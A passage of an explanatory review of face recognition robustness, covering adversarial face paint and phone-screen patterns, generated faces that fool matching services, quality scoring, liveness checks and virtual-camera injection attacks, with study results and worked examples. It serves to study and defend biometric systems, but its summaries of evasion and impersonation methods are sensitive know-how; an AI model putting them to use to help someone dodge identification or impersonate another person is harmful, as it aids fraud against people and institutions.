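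### Face paint

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested simple painted patterns meant to work on any face. They took 1,120 photos of 20 people, with and without paint, in five poses and at two distances. The table shows how often networks recognised two photos as the same person.

| Network | No paint | Random pattern | Best computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
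| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| TransFace, a vision transformer | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| Average of all ten networks | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

The computed pattern caused about four times as many failures as the random one, but most networks still recognised most people. Someone who relied on the paint would need to know which network a camera used.

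The attack was far stronger in simulation than on painted faces. Before painting anyone, Borsukiewicz and colleagues used an image generator to add the patterns to photos of celebrities. With the same computed pattern, average recognition accuracy was 26% on those pictures and 80% on the volunteers. Errors in painting by hand may explain part of the gap. The volunteers' photos were also easier to recognize because the team took all of each person's pictures on the same day in good light. The paint lowered the scores, but many had started so high that they stayed above the threshold.

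The attack could succeed more often against an old reference photo or a stricter threshold. Several volunteers said they couldn't unlock their phones with Face ID while painted. The paper doesn't report how many tried or whether the random pattern had the same effect.

### Patterns on a phone screen

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed patterns on a phone that the user held in front of their lower face. They designed the patterns using three public networks and tested them on a commercial face recognition camera whose software they could not inspect. Five volunteers each tried five personal patterns, five times per pattern, for a total of 125 attempts per method.

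The best version prevented correct recognition in 56% of attempts, and a second version in 48%. Three earlier methods, shown on the same phone, succeeded in 24% to 28%. According to a caption, the camera still recognised people correctly when the phone showed a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern. But Leonenkova and colleagues give no figures for these controls, so we can't tell how many failures happened just because the phone hid the mouth.

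The 125 attempts involved only five faces and one camera, so they provide little information about other people or products. Even if an attack worked on all five volunteers, that would be weak evidence that it worked on nearly everybody, because an attack that works on only 55% of people would succeed with all five randomly chosen people about one time in 20.

The demonstration also gives no FMR for the camera, so we don't know how strict its threshold was. Leonenkova and colleagues did not test the manufacturer's defences, which might include checks for a live face.

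A success rate per attempt also does not show how long someone could stay unrecognised. A person with a 56% chance of evading each check would evade five in a row only about 6% of the time if the checks were independent. Real checks are not independent, because a pattern that works once will often work again a second later. Still, someone passing a street camera has to evade recognition for as long as they are in view. At a locked door, evading recognition only keeps an authorised user outside.

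### Use outside research

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Physical Countermeasures* covers patterns on stickers and T-shirts, disguises, and decoys. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, which reproduces an ATLAS case, describes how MITRE's red team, which attacks systems to test them, carried out a physical attack on a commercial face identification service. The team combined the attack with conventional hacking techniques, such as finding valid accounts. PromptRiskDB dates the exercise to 2020 and classes the technique as "demonstrated".

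The case shows that such attacks can work on a commercial product, but it is not evidence that criminals use them. ATLAS also includes tests of other attacks. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* reports that the catalogue accepted an injection attack developed by the red team of iProov, which sells identity checks. There is stronger evidence that morphs are used in practice, because border staff have found them.

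None of this shows how often any kind of attack occurs. Patterns used for evasion would be especially hard to count, because a missed match raises no alert and a failed attempt may look like just unusual glasses.

Simpler methods have practical advantages, so they are probably more common. Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that covering the face is usually simpler than their paint and gives stronger anonymity. To impersonate someone, an attacker can show the camera a photo of the victim. The photo's embedding is already close to the one on file, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the network. The main obstacle is a check for a live person, which someone wearing patterned glasses may pass more easily. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face* (2024) suggests that the industry may care less than researchers do about whether an attack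 is hard to notice. The attack in that paper presents printed photos of faces to the camera under specially chosen light.

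## How far natural failures and adversarial vulnerability share a cause

Blur, a turned head and a calculated perturbation all cause errors by moving an embedding to the wrong side of the threshold, so they may share an underlying weakness. In *On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias*, Singh, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) describe a network that gives each person a region, with gaps between the regions. An image that lands in a gap is easy to misidentify, whether or not someone put it there on purpose. Sunglasses, for example, affect the embedding in the same way whether a person wears them to hide or to keep out the sun.

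A shared cause for natural failures and adversarial vulnerability could mean that photos already hard to match are the easiest to attack, that networks are oversensitive to the same kinds of change in both cases, or that a defence against attacks also reduces natural errors. The evidence is strongest for the first possibility and weakest for the last.

### The distance left to the threshold

Suppose a system declares a match at a similarity score of 0.30 or more, which means an angle of up to about 72.5 degrees between the two photos' embeddings. Ana's sharp, frontal live photo lies 45 degrees from her passport photo, so an attacker who wants to prevent the match has to move the live photo's embedding by at least 27.5 degrees. If Ana turns her head and the new photo lies 65 degrees away, a shift of 7.5 degrees is enough. At 75 degrees, the system misses the match without any attack.

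An impersonator starts on the other side of the threshold. Ben's photo lies 90 degrees from Ana's passport photo and has to move 17.5 degrees closer to match. Blurring only Ben's photo usually doesn't bring it closer to a sharp photo of Ana. But if both photos are blurred, or both show a mask, they might lie only 80 degrees apart, leaving 7.5 degrees to close. A poor live photo helps someone trying to avoid a match, but it helps an impersonator mainly when the stored photo is poor in the same way.

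The direction of the movement matters as well as its size. An embedding of 512 numbers can move in many directions that hardly change its angle to the passport photo. If it starts at an angle θ and moves sideways by an angle δ, at right angles to the line towards the passport photo, the new score is:

cos θ · cos δ

If an embedding starts 45 degrees from that of the passport photo, moving it 27.5 degrees sideways lowers the score from 0.71 to 0.63, which is still a clear match. It would have to move about 65 degrees sideways for the score to fall to 0.30. There is no particular reason for bad light or a new haircut to push an embedding directly away from the passport photo, but an attacker calculates the changes that do. An attack can therefore cause a missed match by moving the embedding no further than a harmless natural change might.

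### From angles to pixels

An attacker changes pixels and has no direct control over angles. To prevent a match, the attacker has to change each pixel value by roughly:

ε ≈ (S − τ) / G

S is the current score and τ is the threshold. G is how much the score falls when every pixel value moves one grey level in whichever direction lowers the score. The estimate works only for small changes, because G varies as the image changes. In this invented example, the threshold is again 0.30.

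| Ana's photo | Score | Distance above threshold | G | Grey levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 1.1 |
| Head turned, same sensitivity | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| Head turned, lower sensitivity | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 1.5 |

In the last row, the photo nearer the threshold needs the larger change, so the angle alone doesn't determine which photo is easier to attack. That also depends on how strongly the network responds to small changes in each photo.

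Poor photos could be either easier or harder to attack than good ones. They tend to have shorter embeddings before the system rescales them to length 1, and the same sideways change turns a short vector further. For example, a change of 2 units turns a vector of length 20 by about 6 degrees and one of length 10 by about 11 degrees. But heavily blurred photos of different people collect in a single cluster, which suggests that the remaining differences between them have little effect on the embedding, so small adversarial changes might have little effect too.

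A direct test would take the same faces at several levels of quality, keep the threshold fixed and find the smallest successful perturbation for each photo. The RobFR benchmark measured the smallest successful perturbations but reported only their median over all pairs, which doesn't show whether pairs near the threshold needed smaller ones.

### Whether hard photos are easier to attack

In *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022) changed the distance an attack had to cover while keeping the faces the same. They generated a gallery of artificial faces and attacked 5,000 of them. An attack succeeded if the network placed the altered face closer to somebody else in the gallery than to the original. Because there was no threshold, the distance an attack had to cover depended on how close the nearest other person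 was.

As the gallery grew from 5,000 people to a million, with the limits on the attack unchanged, the share of attacked faces that the networks still identified correctly fell from about 85% to about 70%. In a larger gallery, the nearest other person is usually closer, so a smaller movement is enough to cause a misidentification. This supports the distance argument, although the distance shrank because the gallery was more crowded, not because the photos were worse.

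*Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (Goswami, Ratha and colleagues, 2018) provides evidence about poor photos. Goswami and colleagues drew thin black lines from one edge of the picture to the opposite edge on half the photos in two collections. They used 858 frontal photos of 518 people from MEDS-II, and 4,688 photos of 293 people from PaSC, with faces they describe as low-resolution. The table shows the share of genuine pairs that each system accepted at an FMR of 1%.

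| System | MEDS-II, original | MEDS-II, lines | PaSC, original | PaSC, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFace | 66.7% | 49.5% | 39.4% | 10.1% |
| VGG-Face | 78.4% | 50.3% | 54.3% | 3.2% |
| LightCNN | 89.3% | 80.1% | 60.1% | 24.6% |
| L-CSSE | 89.1% | 81.9% | 61.2% | 43.1% |
| Commercial product without deep learning | 24.1% | 20.9% | 40.3% | 24.3% |

Every system lost a larger share of its matches on PaSC than on MEDS-II. VGG-Face, for example, lost 94% on PaSC and 36% on MEDS-II. We would expect this if the PaSC pairs started closer to the threshold, but the collections also differ in their people and cameras, and a line one pixel wide hides more of a small face. The commercial product doesn't fit the threshold explanation, because it accepted fewer original pairs on MEDS-II than on PaSC but lost a smaller share of them. The result also concerns image damage in general, not attacks designed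 for a particular network, because nobody calculated where to put the lines.

A person who is hard to recognise may even be harder to impersonate. In *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016), Rozsa, Günther and Boult altered one photo of each of 12 celebrities to try to make a network mistake them for each of 2,622 people. When the network classified faces by choosing from a fixed list of names, each celebrity failed to impersonate between 41 and 45 people, who were more or less the same each time. Rozsa and colleagues suggest that the network already had trouble recognising these people, which left the attack with no clear target. When the system compared embeddings instead, the celebrities could impersonate them too.

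The starting face also mattered. Photos of Halle Berry and Ewan McGregor needed fainter changes than one of Hugh Laurie, whose face is more distinctive. Rozsa and colleagues think that a face close to the average already lies near many others. If they are right, the people most likely to match a stranger by accident could also impersonate others most easily. The study used only 12 photos and did not measure how average each face was, so this explanation is only a suggestion.

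Photos already close to a missed match are plausibly easier to use for evasion, though the size of the effect is unknown. Whether a poor photo makes impersonation easier depends on which photo is poor and whether its poor quality brings the two people's embeddings closer together.

### Noise, lines and calculated perturbations

Goswami and colleagues also compared simple damage with attacks calculated for the network. They tried DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters a network's answer, and a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many photos. They report that simple damage reduced VGG-Face's accuracy on PaSC about as much as these attacks did, and conclude that an attacker doesn't need a sophisticated method.

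This conclusion is reasonable, but equal damage does not imply a common weakness, because the changes differed greatly in size. For one kind of distortion, Goswami and colleagues flipped one of the three most significant bits in random pixels, which changes a pixel's value by 128, 64 or 32 grey levels. A calculated perturbation can succeed by changing pixel values by one or two levels, because the effects of its changes don't cancel out as those of random changes do.

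The noise almost completely defeated VGG-Face. On PaSC the network accepted 1.3% of genuine pairs at a threshold where it also accepted 1% of pairs of strangers, so its scores hardly separated the two. The noise could have produced this result by only lowering the scores of genuine pairs, or by also making photos of different people more alike, as masks do.

Goswami and colleagues found that many of the network's filters responded mainly to the noise and not to the face. Their detector measures how far each layer's output differs from its usual average, and they apply it to both simple damage and calculated attacks. To limit the harm, they switch off the filters that the damage affects most. Their work shows that both kinds of change leave traces inside the network. But almost any unusual photo would produce outputs far from the average, so a detector that catches both is weak evidence that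 they depend on the same weakness.

*Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that natural and adversarial failures differ because an attacker tailors adversarial noise to one image and one network. It also states that deep networks are remarkably robust to ordinary noise, which is hard to reconcile with OODFace, where noise did the most harm.

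Their defence is a better test of how far attacks resemble natural variation. It describes each photo as an average face plus a weighted sum of patterns that account for most of the differences between ordinary face photos. A network chooses which patterns to keep for each photo, and the system discards everything else. If adversarial noise consisted of the same patterns as natural variation, removing it would also remove much of the face.

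The table shows the error rate on LFW at the threshold where the FMR and the FNMR are equal (the equal error rate). The attack was projected gradient descent, with noise equal to 4% of the image's overall magnitude. In the last row, Ren and colleagues designed the noise to survive a filter that keeps only the 1,500 most important patterns.

| Photos | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
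| Unaltered | 0.44% | 1.01% |
| Ordinary attack | 99.71% | 14.19% |
| Attack designed to survive the filter | 54.86% | 38.68% |

The defence removed most of the effect of the ordinary attack with little loss of accuracy, so much of the harmful noise must have been outside the patterns it kept. The attack that took the defence into account still did a lot of damage, but much less than the ordinary attack did to the undefended network. Evidently, harmful changes also exist within the common patterns, but they are less effective than changes of the same size outside them. However, these patterns describe pixel values, and a turned head or an older face involves more than adding a few of them together.

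### Searching through natural changes

Pérez and colleagues approached the question from the opposite side. They let an attacker change only things that also vary naturally. They used an image generator called StyleGAN and adjusted five attributes: pose, age, gender, smile and glasses. The program searched for the combination most likely to make the network choose the wrong person, within this limit:

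(δ₁ / ε₁)² + (δ₂ / ε₂)² + … + (δ₅ / ε₅)² ≤ 1

Here δ is the change in an attribute and ε is the largest change allowed if nothing else changes. For example, an attack that uses 60% of its allowance for glasses can use up to 80% of its allowance for pose, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Pérez and colleagues chose the allowances by looking at many generated faces and judging whether they still seemed to show the same person.

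With a gallery of 100,000 people, ArcFace still identified 84.9% of the attacked faces, and two versions of FaceNet identified 76.9% and 71.0%. ArcFace identified 98.3% when the limit on the changes was four times tighter and 4.1% when it was eight times looser, though changes that large may turn the face into somebody else's. Small natural changes can therefore cause errors, but they did not for most faces.

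The search used glasses the most on all three networks. Pose came next for ArcFace and age for the two versions of FaceNet, while smile and gender came last. The order was different in OODFace, where simulated ageing lowered AdaFace's accuracy by about 3 percentage points and added glasses and fringes lowered it by only half a point. Changes of expression and head angle also lowered it by about 3 points each. Such similar losses from such different edits suggest that the image generators caused much of the damage, so OODFace is a poor guide to which natural changes matter most.

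The experiment has similar limitations because it used only generated faces. StyleGAN may leave artefacts, and adjusting one attribute can also alter others. The main results also don't compare the search with random changes within the same bounds, so we can't tell how much more harm it did than ordinary variation in pose, age and glasses would have.

Pérez and colleagues also used a mathematical result that links random changes to the worst possible change. A technique called randomised smoothing makes many random variants of a face and lets the network identify each one. The averaged answer can't change as long as the total change to the face stays below:

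R = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

σ sets the size of the random changes, p₁ is the share of variants that the network identifies as the leading person and p₂ the share for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, shares of 90% and 5% guarantee the answer up to R = 0.73, and shares of 60% and 40% guarantee it only up to 0.13. A network that identifies nearly all random variants correctly thus gains some protection against calculated changes, provided the system uses the averaged answer.

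Few faces had a guarantee that covered the whole permitted range. Pérez and colleagues conclude from this that stronger attacks would fool the networks, but the absence of a guarantee does not prove that a successful attack exists.

Attacks that move the landmarks of a face also suggest some overlap. Singh and colleagues report that Ali Dabouei and colleagues used such attacks to fool leading networks more than 98% of the time. Slight distortions of the face can also occur naturally, though rarely in the form that does the most harm. Natural variation and attacks therefore expose some of the same weaknesses, but the attacks that change an image least use faint pixel patterns that are mostly unlike the differences between ordinary photos.

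### Generated faces that match a chosen person

Attackers can also fool a face recognition system without perturbing an image. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) generated natural-looking faces that a system matches with a chosen target but that people would see as somebody else. Amazon's CompareFaces service accepted more than 93% of them at its default threshold. Up to 13.7% scored above 99%, exceeding the level Amazon suggests for law enforcement. A dating app also gave verification badges to accounts with such profile photos, although the person who took the live check differed visibly from the face in the photo, for example in gender.

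Kim and colleagues propose that faces with a common attribute, such as being male, fill a region that extends through many dimensions of the embedding space. If the region extends through k of the space's d dimensions, the point in it that best matches a randomly chosen target has an average squared cosine similarity of k / d to that target. With d = 512 and k = 128, that is 0.25, so the typical similarity is about 0.50, or an angle of 60 degrees. Many systems accept angles of up to about 70 degrees, so the region would contain a match for almost any target.

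This is compatible with a very low false match rate. If embeddings were spread evenly over the sphere, the scores between strangers would average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 / √512, or about 0.04. A score of 0.34, which corresponds to 70 degrees, would be nearly eight standard deviations above the average, so a stranger would almost never reach it by chance. An attacker who can choose any point in the region and produce a face for it doesn't depend on chance. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, but the false match rate still measures only how often existing people match each other, not whether someone could construct a different-looking face that matches.

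Kim and colleagues tested their idea on four attributes: male, female, White and Black. They combined points within each region and checked that the resulting faces kept the attribute. They treat the result as proof, but it only supports the idea, because a region that passes this check could still contain points that correspond to no realistic face. The success against Amazon's service is stronger evidence that enough suitable points exist.

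Each generated face has to match only one target, whereas a "master face" has to match many. The generated photo can be sharp, frontal and well lit, so adversarial vulnerability doesn't depend on poor image quality. Morphs and generated faces both exploit the tolerance that lets a system match an old passport photo to its owner, but a generated face doesn't have to resemble the person it matches.

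### Why one defence rarely solves both problems

If natural errors and vulnerability to attacks had the same cause, adversarial training should also help with fog, noise and blur. Kang and colleagues tested this in OODFace with seven adversarially trained networks. The table compares these networks' average accuracy on LFW with that of four ordinary networks trained with the same kinds of loss function.

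| Photos | Ordinary networks | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| JPEG compression | 98.9% | 88.5% |
| Defocus blur | 88.6% | 79.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 86.7% | 75.1% |
| Patches over the face | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Low contrast | 89.4% | 61.5% |
| Fog | 91.0% | 58.1% |
| Average of all 20 corruptions | 92.9% | 77.9% |

The adversarially trained networks did worse in every row. Part of the gap comes from their lower accuracy on unaltered photos, so it is fairer to compare how far each group fell from its own accuracy on those photos. Defocus blur lowered accuracy by 10 or 11 percentage points in both groups. Gaussian noise lowered it by 13 points in the ordinary networks and 14 in the adversarially trained ones. Fog lowered it by 8 points in the ordinary networks and 31 in the adversarially trained ones.

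The most informative result is that adversarial training did not help with noise. Noisy photos look more like adversarial examples than foggy photos or photos of covered faces do, and adversarial training should reduce the reliance on fine texture that makes noise so harmful.

Defended networks may lose so much accuracy in fog and low contrast because they treat what remains of the face as adversarial noise. At OODFace's most severe level of low contrast, two areas that were 100 grey levels apart end up only 5 levels apart. OODFace followed RobFR in choosing its defended networks, and RobFR's were trained to ignore changes of up to 8 levels. If this explanation is right, resistance to attack directly causes this kind of natural failure. The ordinary and defended networks may also have been trained on different photos, which could account for some of the difference between them.

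Filters that clean the image made little difference. An ordinary network averaged 91.2% on corrupted photos with no filter, 91.2% with fewer grey levels, 90.9% after JPEG compression and 90.7% after random resizing and padding.

Adversarial training does not always carry over even from one kind of attack to another. Ren and colleagues tested defended networks on TALFW, a set of LFW photos with perturbations made to transfer between networks. The equal error rate was 39.7% without a defence and between 39.2% and 40.3% with three defences that used adversarial training. The same defences worked much better against stickers added digitally to the forehead, raising the share of cases in which the system avoided a false match with the attacker's target from 25.6% to between 89% and 93%.

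Greater accuracy on ordinary photos does not by itself protect a system from attack, and an early result seemed to show that it made attacks easier. Rozsa and colleagues attacked two systems, one that compared embeddings by cosine and one that used the straight-line distance between them. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the cosine system was more accurate, but slightly fainter changes were enough to fool it. On a scale where 1 means that the original and altered photos look identical, altered photos of Naomi Watts averaged 0.989 for the cosine system and 0.987 for the other.

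Both systems used the same network, so the result reflects the choice of distance more than accuracy, and the difference is too small to matter in practice. In the search by Pérez and colleagues, ArcFace withstood more attacks than FaceNet, although ArcFace is more accurate in many ordinary tests. An operator therefore can't infer a network's resistance to attack from its accuracy.

ARoFace is the clearest case where a method borrowed from attacks reduced natural errors. It searches for the most harmful misalignments and trains networks on them, which helped because face detectors do misalign faces. Standard adversarial training searches through faint pixel patterns that cameras hardly ever produce. A developer could search for harmful changes in pose, lighting or blur in a similar way, but would still have to test separately whether the network resisted pixel perturbations.

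Better cameras and stricter photo rules are the simplest measures that could help with both natural failures and attacks. If they bring Ana's live photo from 65 to 45 degrees from her passport photo, the system has 20 more degrees of margin before it misses the match. The extra margin may make evasion harder, but it won't reliably stop an attacker with access to the network, who can defeat even a good photo with a faint change. These measures also do nothing against a generated face that already meets the photo rules.

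## Quality and liveness checks before the match

When someone unlocks a phone, opens a bank account from home or walks up to an automatic border gate, no clerk is there to refuse a blurred photo or notice that the person is holding up a picture of somebody else. The software has to do this instead, and it may run three checks before it compares embeddings. A quality check estimates whether the photo is good enough to match. A presentation-attack check, often called a liveness check, looks for signs that the camera is pointing at a photo, a screen or a mask. An injection-attack check tests whether the images came from the camera.

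### Where the checks sit

At a border gate, the agency owns the camera and the lighting, and the gate can retake a poor photo. An attacker would have to get inside the equipment to inject an image, so the main threat is something worn or held in front of the lens. Some gates have no special sensors to detect such attacks, so software on a server has to find them from the photo alone.

A phone maker controls both the camera and the software, so it can add depth or infrared sensors that make a flat photo much easier to detect.

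Opening an account remotely is harder to protect. Applicants photograph an identity document and then themselves, unsupervised and on their own device, so the bank controls neither the camera nor the lighting. An attacker may also have modified the device, so the injection check matters most here. In tests by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), many systems had trouble computing an embedding from the document photo, often because the face was rotated, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*. The better systems performed consistently across phones, but most made it hard to choose a threshold that gave the intended false match rate.

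NIST considers a quality check most useful at enrolment, when there is no earlier photo of the person to compare with the new one. A bad reference photo can cause errors for as long as the system keeps it.

### Testing a quality score

Some quality software gives each photo a single score, and some measures specific defects. A single score is enough to trigger a retake, but the person can't tell from it what to change. *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)* (Yang, 2025) gives an example in which the software measures a yaw of 20 degrees and a slightly open mouth, then prompts the person to face forward and close their mouth.

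Algorithms vary in how accurately they measure image defects. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2024) compared algorithms' estimates of the share of a face that was covered against the true share. The best algorithm was off by an average of 4 percentage points and the worst by 28. Some of the large errors probably came from different definitions, such as counting a beard as a covering.

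The usual test of a single quality score is to discard the lowest-scoring photos and see how far the false non-match rate (FNMR) falls. Yang illustrates this with eight pairs of photos, each pair showing the same person. Three pairs fail to match, so the FNMR starts at 37.5%. The table lists the live photos from worst to best.

| Quality score | Similarity score | Match? | FNMR after discarding this photo and all worse ones |
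|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.57 | no | 29% (2 of 7) |
| 29 | 0.90 | yes | 33% (2 of 6) |
| 32 | 0.72 | no | 20% (1 of 5) |
| 57 | 0.81 | yes | 25% (1 of 4) |
| 68 | 0.85 | yes | 33% (1 of 3) |
| 74 | 0.60 | no | 0% (0 of 2) |
| 94 | 0.91 | yes | 0% (0 of 1) |
| 97 | 0.97 | yes | no photos left |

The system has to discard six photos here to bring the FNMR to zero. With a perfect quality score, which would rank the three failures lowest, it would have to discard only three. Discarding a photo that would have matched raises the FNMR, because the same number of failures is then a larger share of the remaining photos.

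NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* applies this method to border photos compared with visa photos. It sets the thresholds of 15 accurate recognition algorithms to give an FNMR of 1%, then discards the 1% or 5% of border photos rated worst. Discarding photos at random would leave the FNMR at about 1%. In 2022, discarding the 1% rated worst by an algorithm from ROC (then Rank One Computing) lowered the FNMR to 0.59%, according to Biometric Update's *Rank One stands out in NIST test of image quality assessment*. In *Ranked #1 for FATE by NIST*, the supplier Daon reports its own August 2025 result as 0.30% after discarding 5%.

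If 100,000 travellers each had one photo taken in a day, about 1,000 photos would fail to match without a filter. Daon's algorithm would discard 5,000 photos and leave about 285 failures among the other 95,000. It would catch about 715 failures, but the other 4,285 or so photos it discarded would have matched. That is worthwhile if a retake takes a few seconds, but not if each rejected traveller has to queue for an officer.

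Progress has been slow. Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests* noted in September 2025 that algorithms from 2022 and 2023 were still among the top five in several categories. Quality scores are best at finding the least recognisable images, and the benefit shrinks when NIST tests them on finding the worst 5% of photos instead of the worst 0.5%. They also do worse on photos from unattended kiosks, where quality checks are most needed.

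### When a quality filter makes little difference

Many European border systems are likely to use OFIQ, free software that implements the international standard for face image quality, ISO/IEC 29794-5. Germany's information security office developed it, and eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border databases, maintains it. OFIQ's overall score comes from MagFace, a network trained so that the length of an embedding reflects the quality of the photo. *Face Image Sample Quality with OFIQ* (Busch, 2026) shows example faces with scores from 84 down to 7. Busch, who works on the project, calls OFIQ the best performer in NIST's discard test, although other algorithms came first in NIST's 2025 rankings.

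DHS researchers, by contrast, tested OFIQ with 16 commercial recognition systems and called its usefulness for the department "extremely limited", according to Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases*. The systems accurately matched many faces that OFIQ rated very poor, so filtering them out barely reduced errors. In some cases, a retake took time without producing a noticeably better photo. The researchers thought OFIQ might still help to choose the best of several photos. Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration* cites the size of the dataset and the choice of systems as limitations of the study.

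The two sets of results are compatible. NIST chooses thresholds that make 1% of genuine comparisons fail, so there are always errors that a filter could remove. When a system already matches nearly everyone, a filter can improve little. An agency can find out which case applies by running the discard test on its own photos with its own recognition software.

Image quality can be a serious problem even where a filter does little to solve it. Biometric Update's *Biometric face image quality standard draft released along with assessment tool* reports that image quality was the main challenge to accurate matching in DHS's 2022 technology trials.

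### Why two good photos can match poorly

A quality score computed from one photo can't predict a failed match caused by how two photos differ. Suppose Ana is lit from the left in one photo and from the right in another, and this moves their embeddings 30 degrees in opposite directions from that of an evenly lit photo. Each has a similarity of 0.87 to the evenly lit photo, but they are 60 degrees apart, so their similarity to each other is only 0.50. A system with a threshold of 0.60 would match both with the evenly lit photo but not with each other.

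Beveridge, Phillips and colleagues (2011), in *When High-Quality Face Images Match Poorly*, looked for such cases among 9,307 photos of 570 people, taken with a good camera while the person looked at the lens. They combined the scores of three leading algorithms from 2006 and labelled the highest-scoring pairs of the same person "easy" and the lowest-scoring "hard". No photo was easy to match with every other photo of the same person, and only 86 were always hard, which suggests that a photo's quality depends partly on which photo it is compared with. The researchers called another 214 photos "contrary" because each formed a hard pair with one photo and an easy pair with another, and its partner in the hard pair also formed an easy pair with some other photo.

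The hard pairs among these contrary photos always came from two different places, while the easy pairs nearly always came from the same place. Lighting changes with location, so Beveridge and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two. The algorithms predate today's neural networks, which handle changes in light far better, so the counts are a poor guide to current error rates. But the problem of comparing photos from different places remains, and a passport photo and a gate photo nearly always come from different places.

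### The two error rates of a liveness check

A liveness check can accept an attack or reject a genuine user. In ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international testing standard, the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the check classifies as genuine, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it classifies as attacks. A stricter threshold for classifying a presentation as genuine lowers the APCER but raises the BPCER.

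Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones. The algorithms used only ordinary colour photos or video, with no extra sensors and no instructions to blink or turn the head. They tested all 82 on detecting impersonation and 27 of them on detecting evasion as well. The table gives the best result for each kind of attack on still photos.

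| Attack | Impersonation: APCER at 1% BPCER | Impersonation: BPCER at 1% APCER | Evasion: APCER at 1% BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or tablet screen | 0% | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| The same, with edges and hands out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% | 6% |
| Silicone mask over the whole head | 0% | 0.03% | 5% |
| Surgical or cloth mask | not tested | not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% | 13% |
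| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20.0% | 62% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 14% |

Each figure comes from the algorithm that did best on that attack, so an operator who buys one product can't expect the best result in every row. Ngan and colleagues found that only a small share of the algorithms detected attacks well. The zero miss rate for silicone masks comes from 207 images, which is too few to rule out a true rate of about 1%.

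Every algorithm was worse at detecting photos and screens when the image left out their edges and the hands holding them, some much worse. These algorithms had evidently learned to rely partly on a visible frame or fingers instead of on signs that the face was flat.

Even the best algorithm would have to reject one genuine user in five to catch 99% of impersonation attempts of undisclosed type 4. An operator can set the BPCER using photos of genuine users, but can't set the APCER for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the columns with a fixed BPCER are closer to what an operator could achieve in practice.

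The test gives some evidence about unexpected attacks, because NIST did not tell developers in advance which attacks it would use. However, published descriptions of all of them existed, so developers could have prepared. Afterwards NIST named only the attacks that several developers detected well, so the undisclosed types look harder partly because of that selection. Even so, on one known kind of evasion, the best of 27 algorithms missed 62% of attacks when limited to 1% false alarms.

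The summed scores of four of the more accurate algorithms gave better results than the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation and most kinds of evasion. Many algorithms did better with video than with a single still image, although NIST had far fewer videos. False alarm rates differed between groups of people, but no group had consistently higher rates across the algorithms. The algorithms date from early 2023, and the test did not cover depth sensors, infrared light or checks that require the user to move, so a current phone may do considerably better.

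### Injection attacks and deepfakes

An attacker can inject a false image by installing a virtual camera, a program that supplies a video file to an app as if it came from the real camera. Ngan and colleagues describe this as a particular concern on personal devices, where an app can't easily distinguish a virtual camera from a real one. Liveness software that looks for paper edges or the texture of a screen may miss the attack, because the injected image contains neither.

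The injected video may be a deepfake, in which a neural network generates or replaces a person's face. Some programs replace the face live, so the victim's face follows the attacker's head movements. A request to blink or turn would stop a printed photo, but these programs can respond to it. Deepfakes and injection are separate problems, since an attacker can also show a deepfake to the camera on a screen or inject a genuine recording.

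An injection check examines where the images came from. An app can look for known virtual cameras, or request a cryptographically signed statement from the phone that nobody has tampered with its software. It can also flash random colours on the screen and check that the face reflects them in the right order. All three checks can cause false rejections. For example, some people use virtual cameras to blur the background in video calls, and older phones may not support signed statements.

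Standards for testing these defences are recent. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers attacks shown to a camera, and NIST's 2023 test excluded injection attacks. In 2024, the European standards body CEN published CEN/TS 18099, a specification for testing injection defences, and ISO has begun work on an international counterpart.

There is little independent evidence about how often injection attacks occur. Grother presented them in June 2026 as one of the two main routes of attack, alongside presentation attacks, but gave no count. Most published figures come from companies that sell defences and count the attempts their own products flagged. These counts include false alarms and omit every successful attack, because the records show a successful attacker as an ordinary customer. A rise may also mean only that the product has improved or that the company has more customers. The figures show that attempts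 happen, but not how many people tried in 2025 or 2026, or how many got through.

### How the checks affect one another

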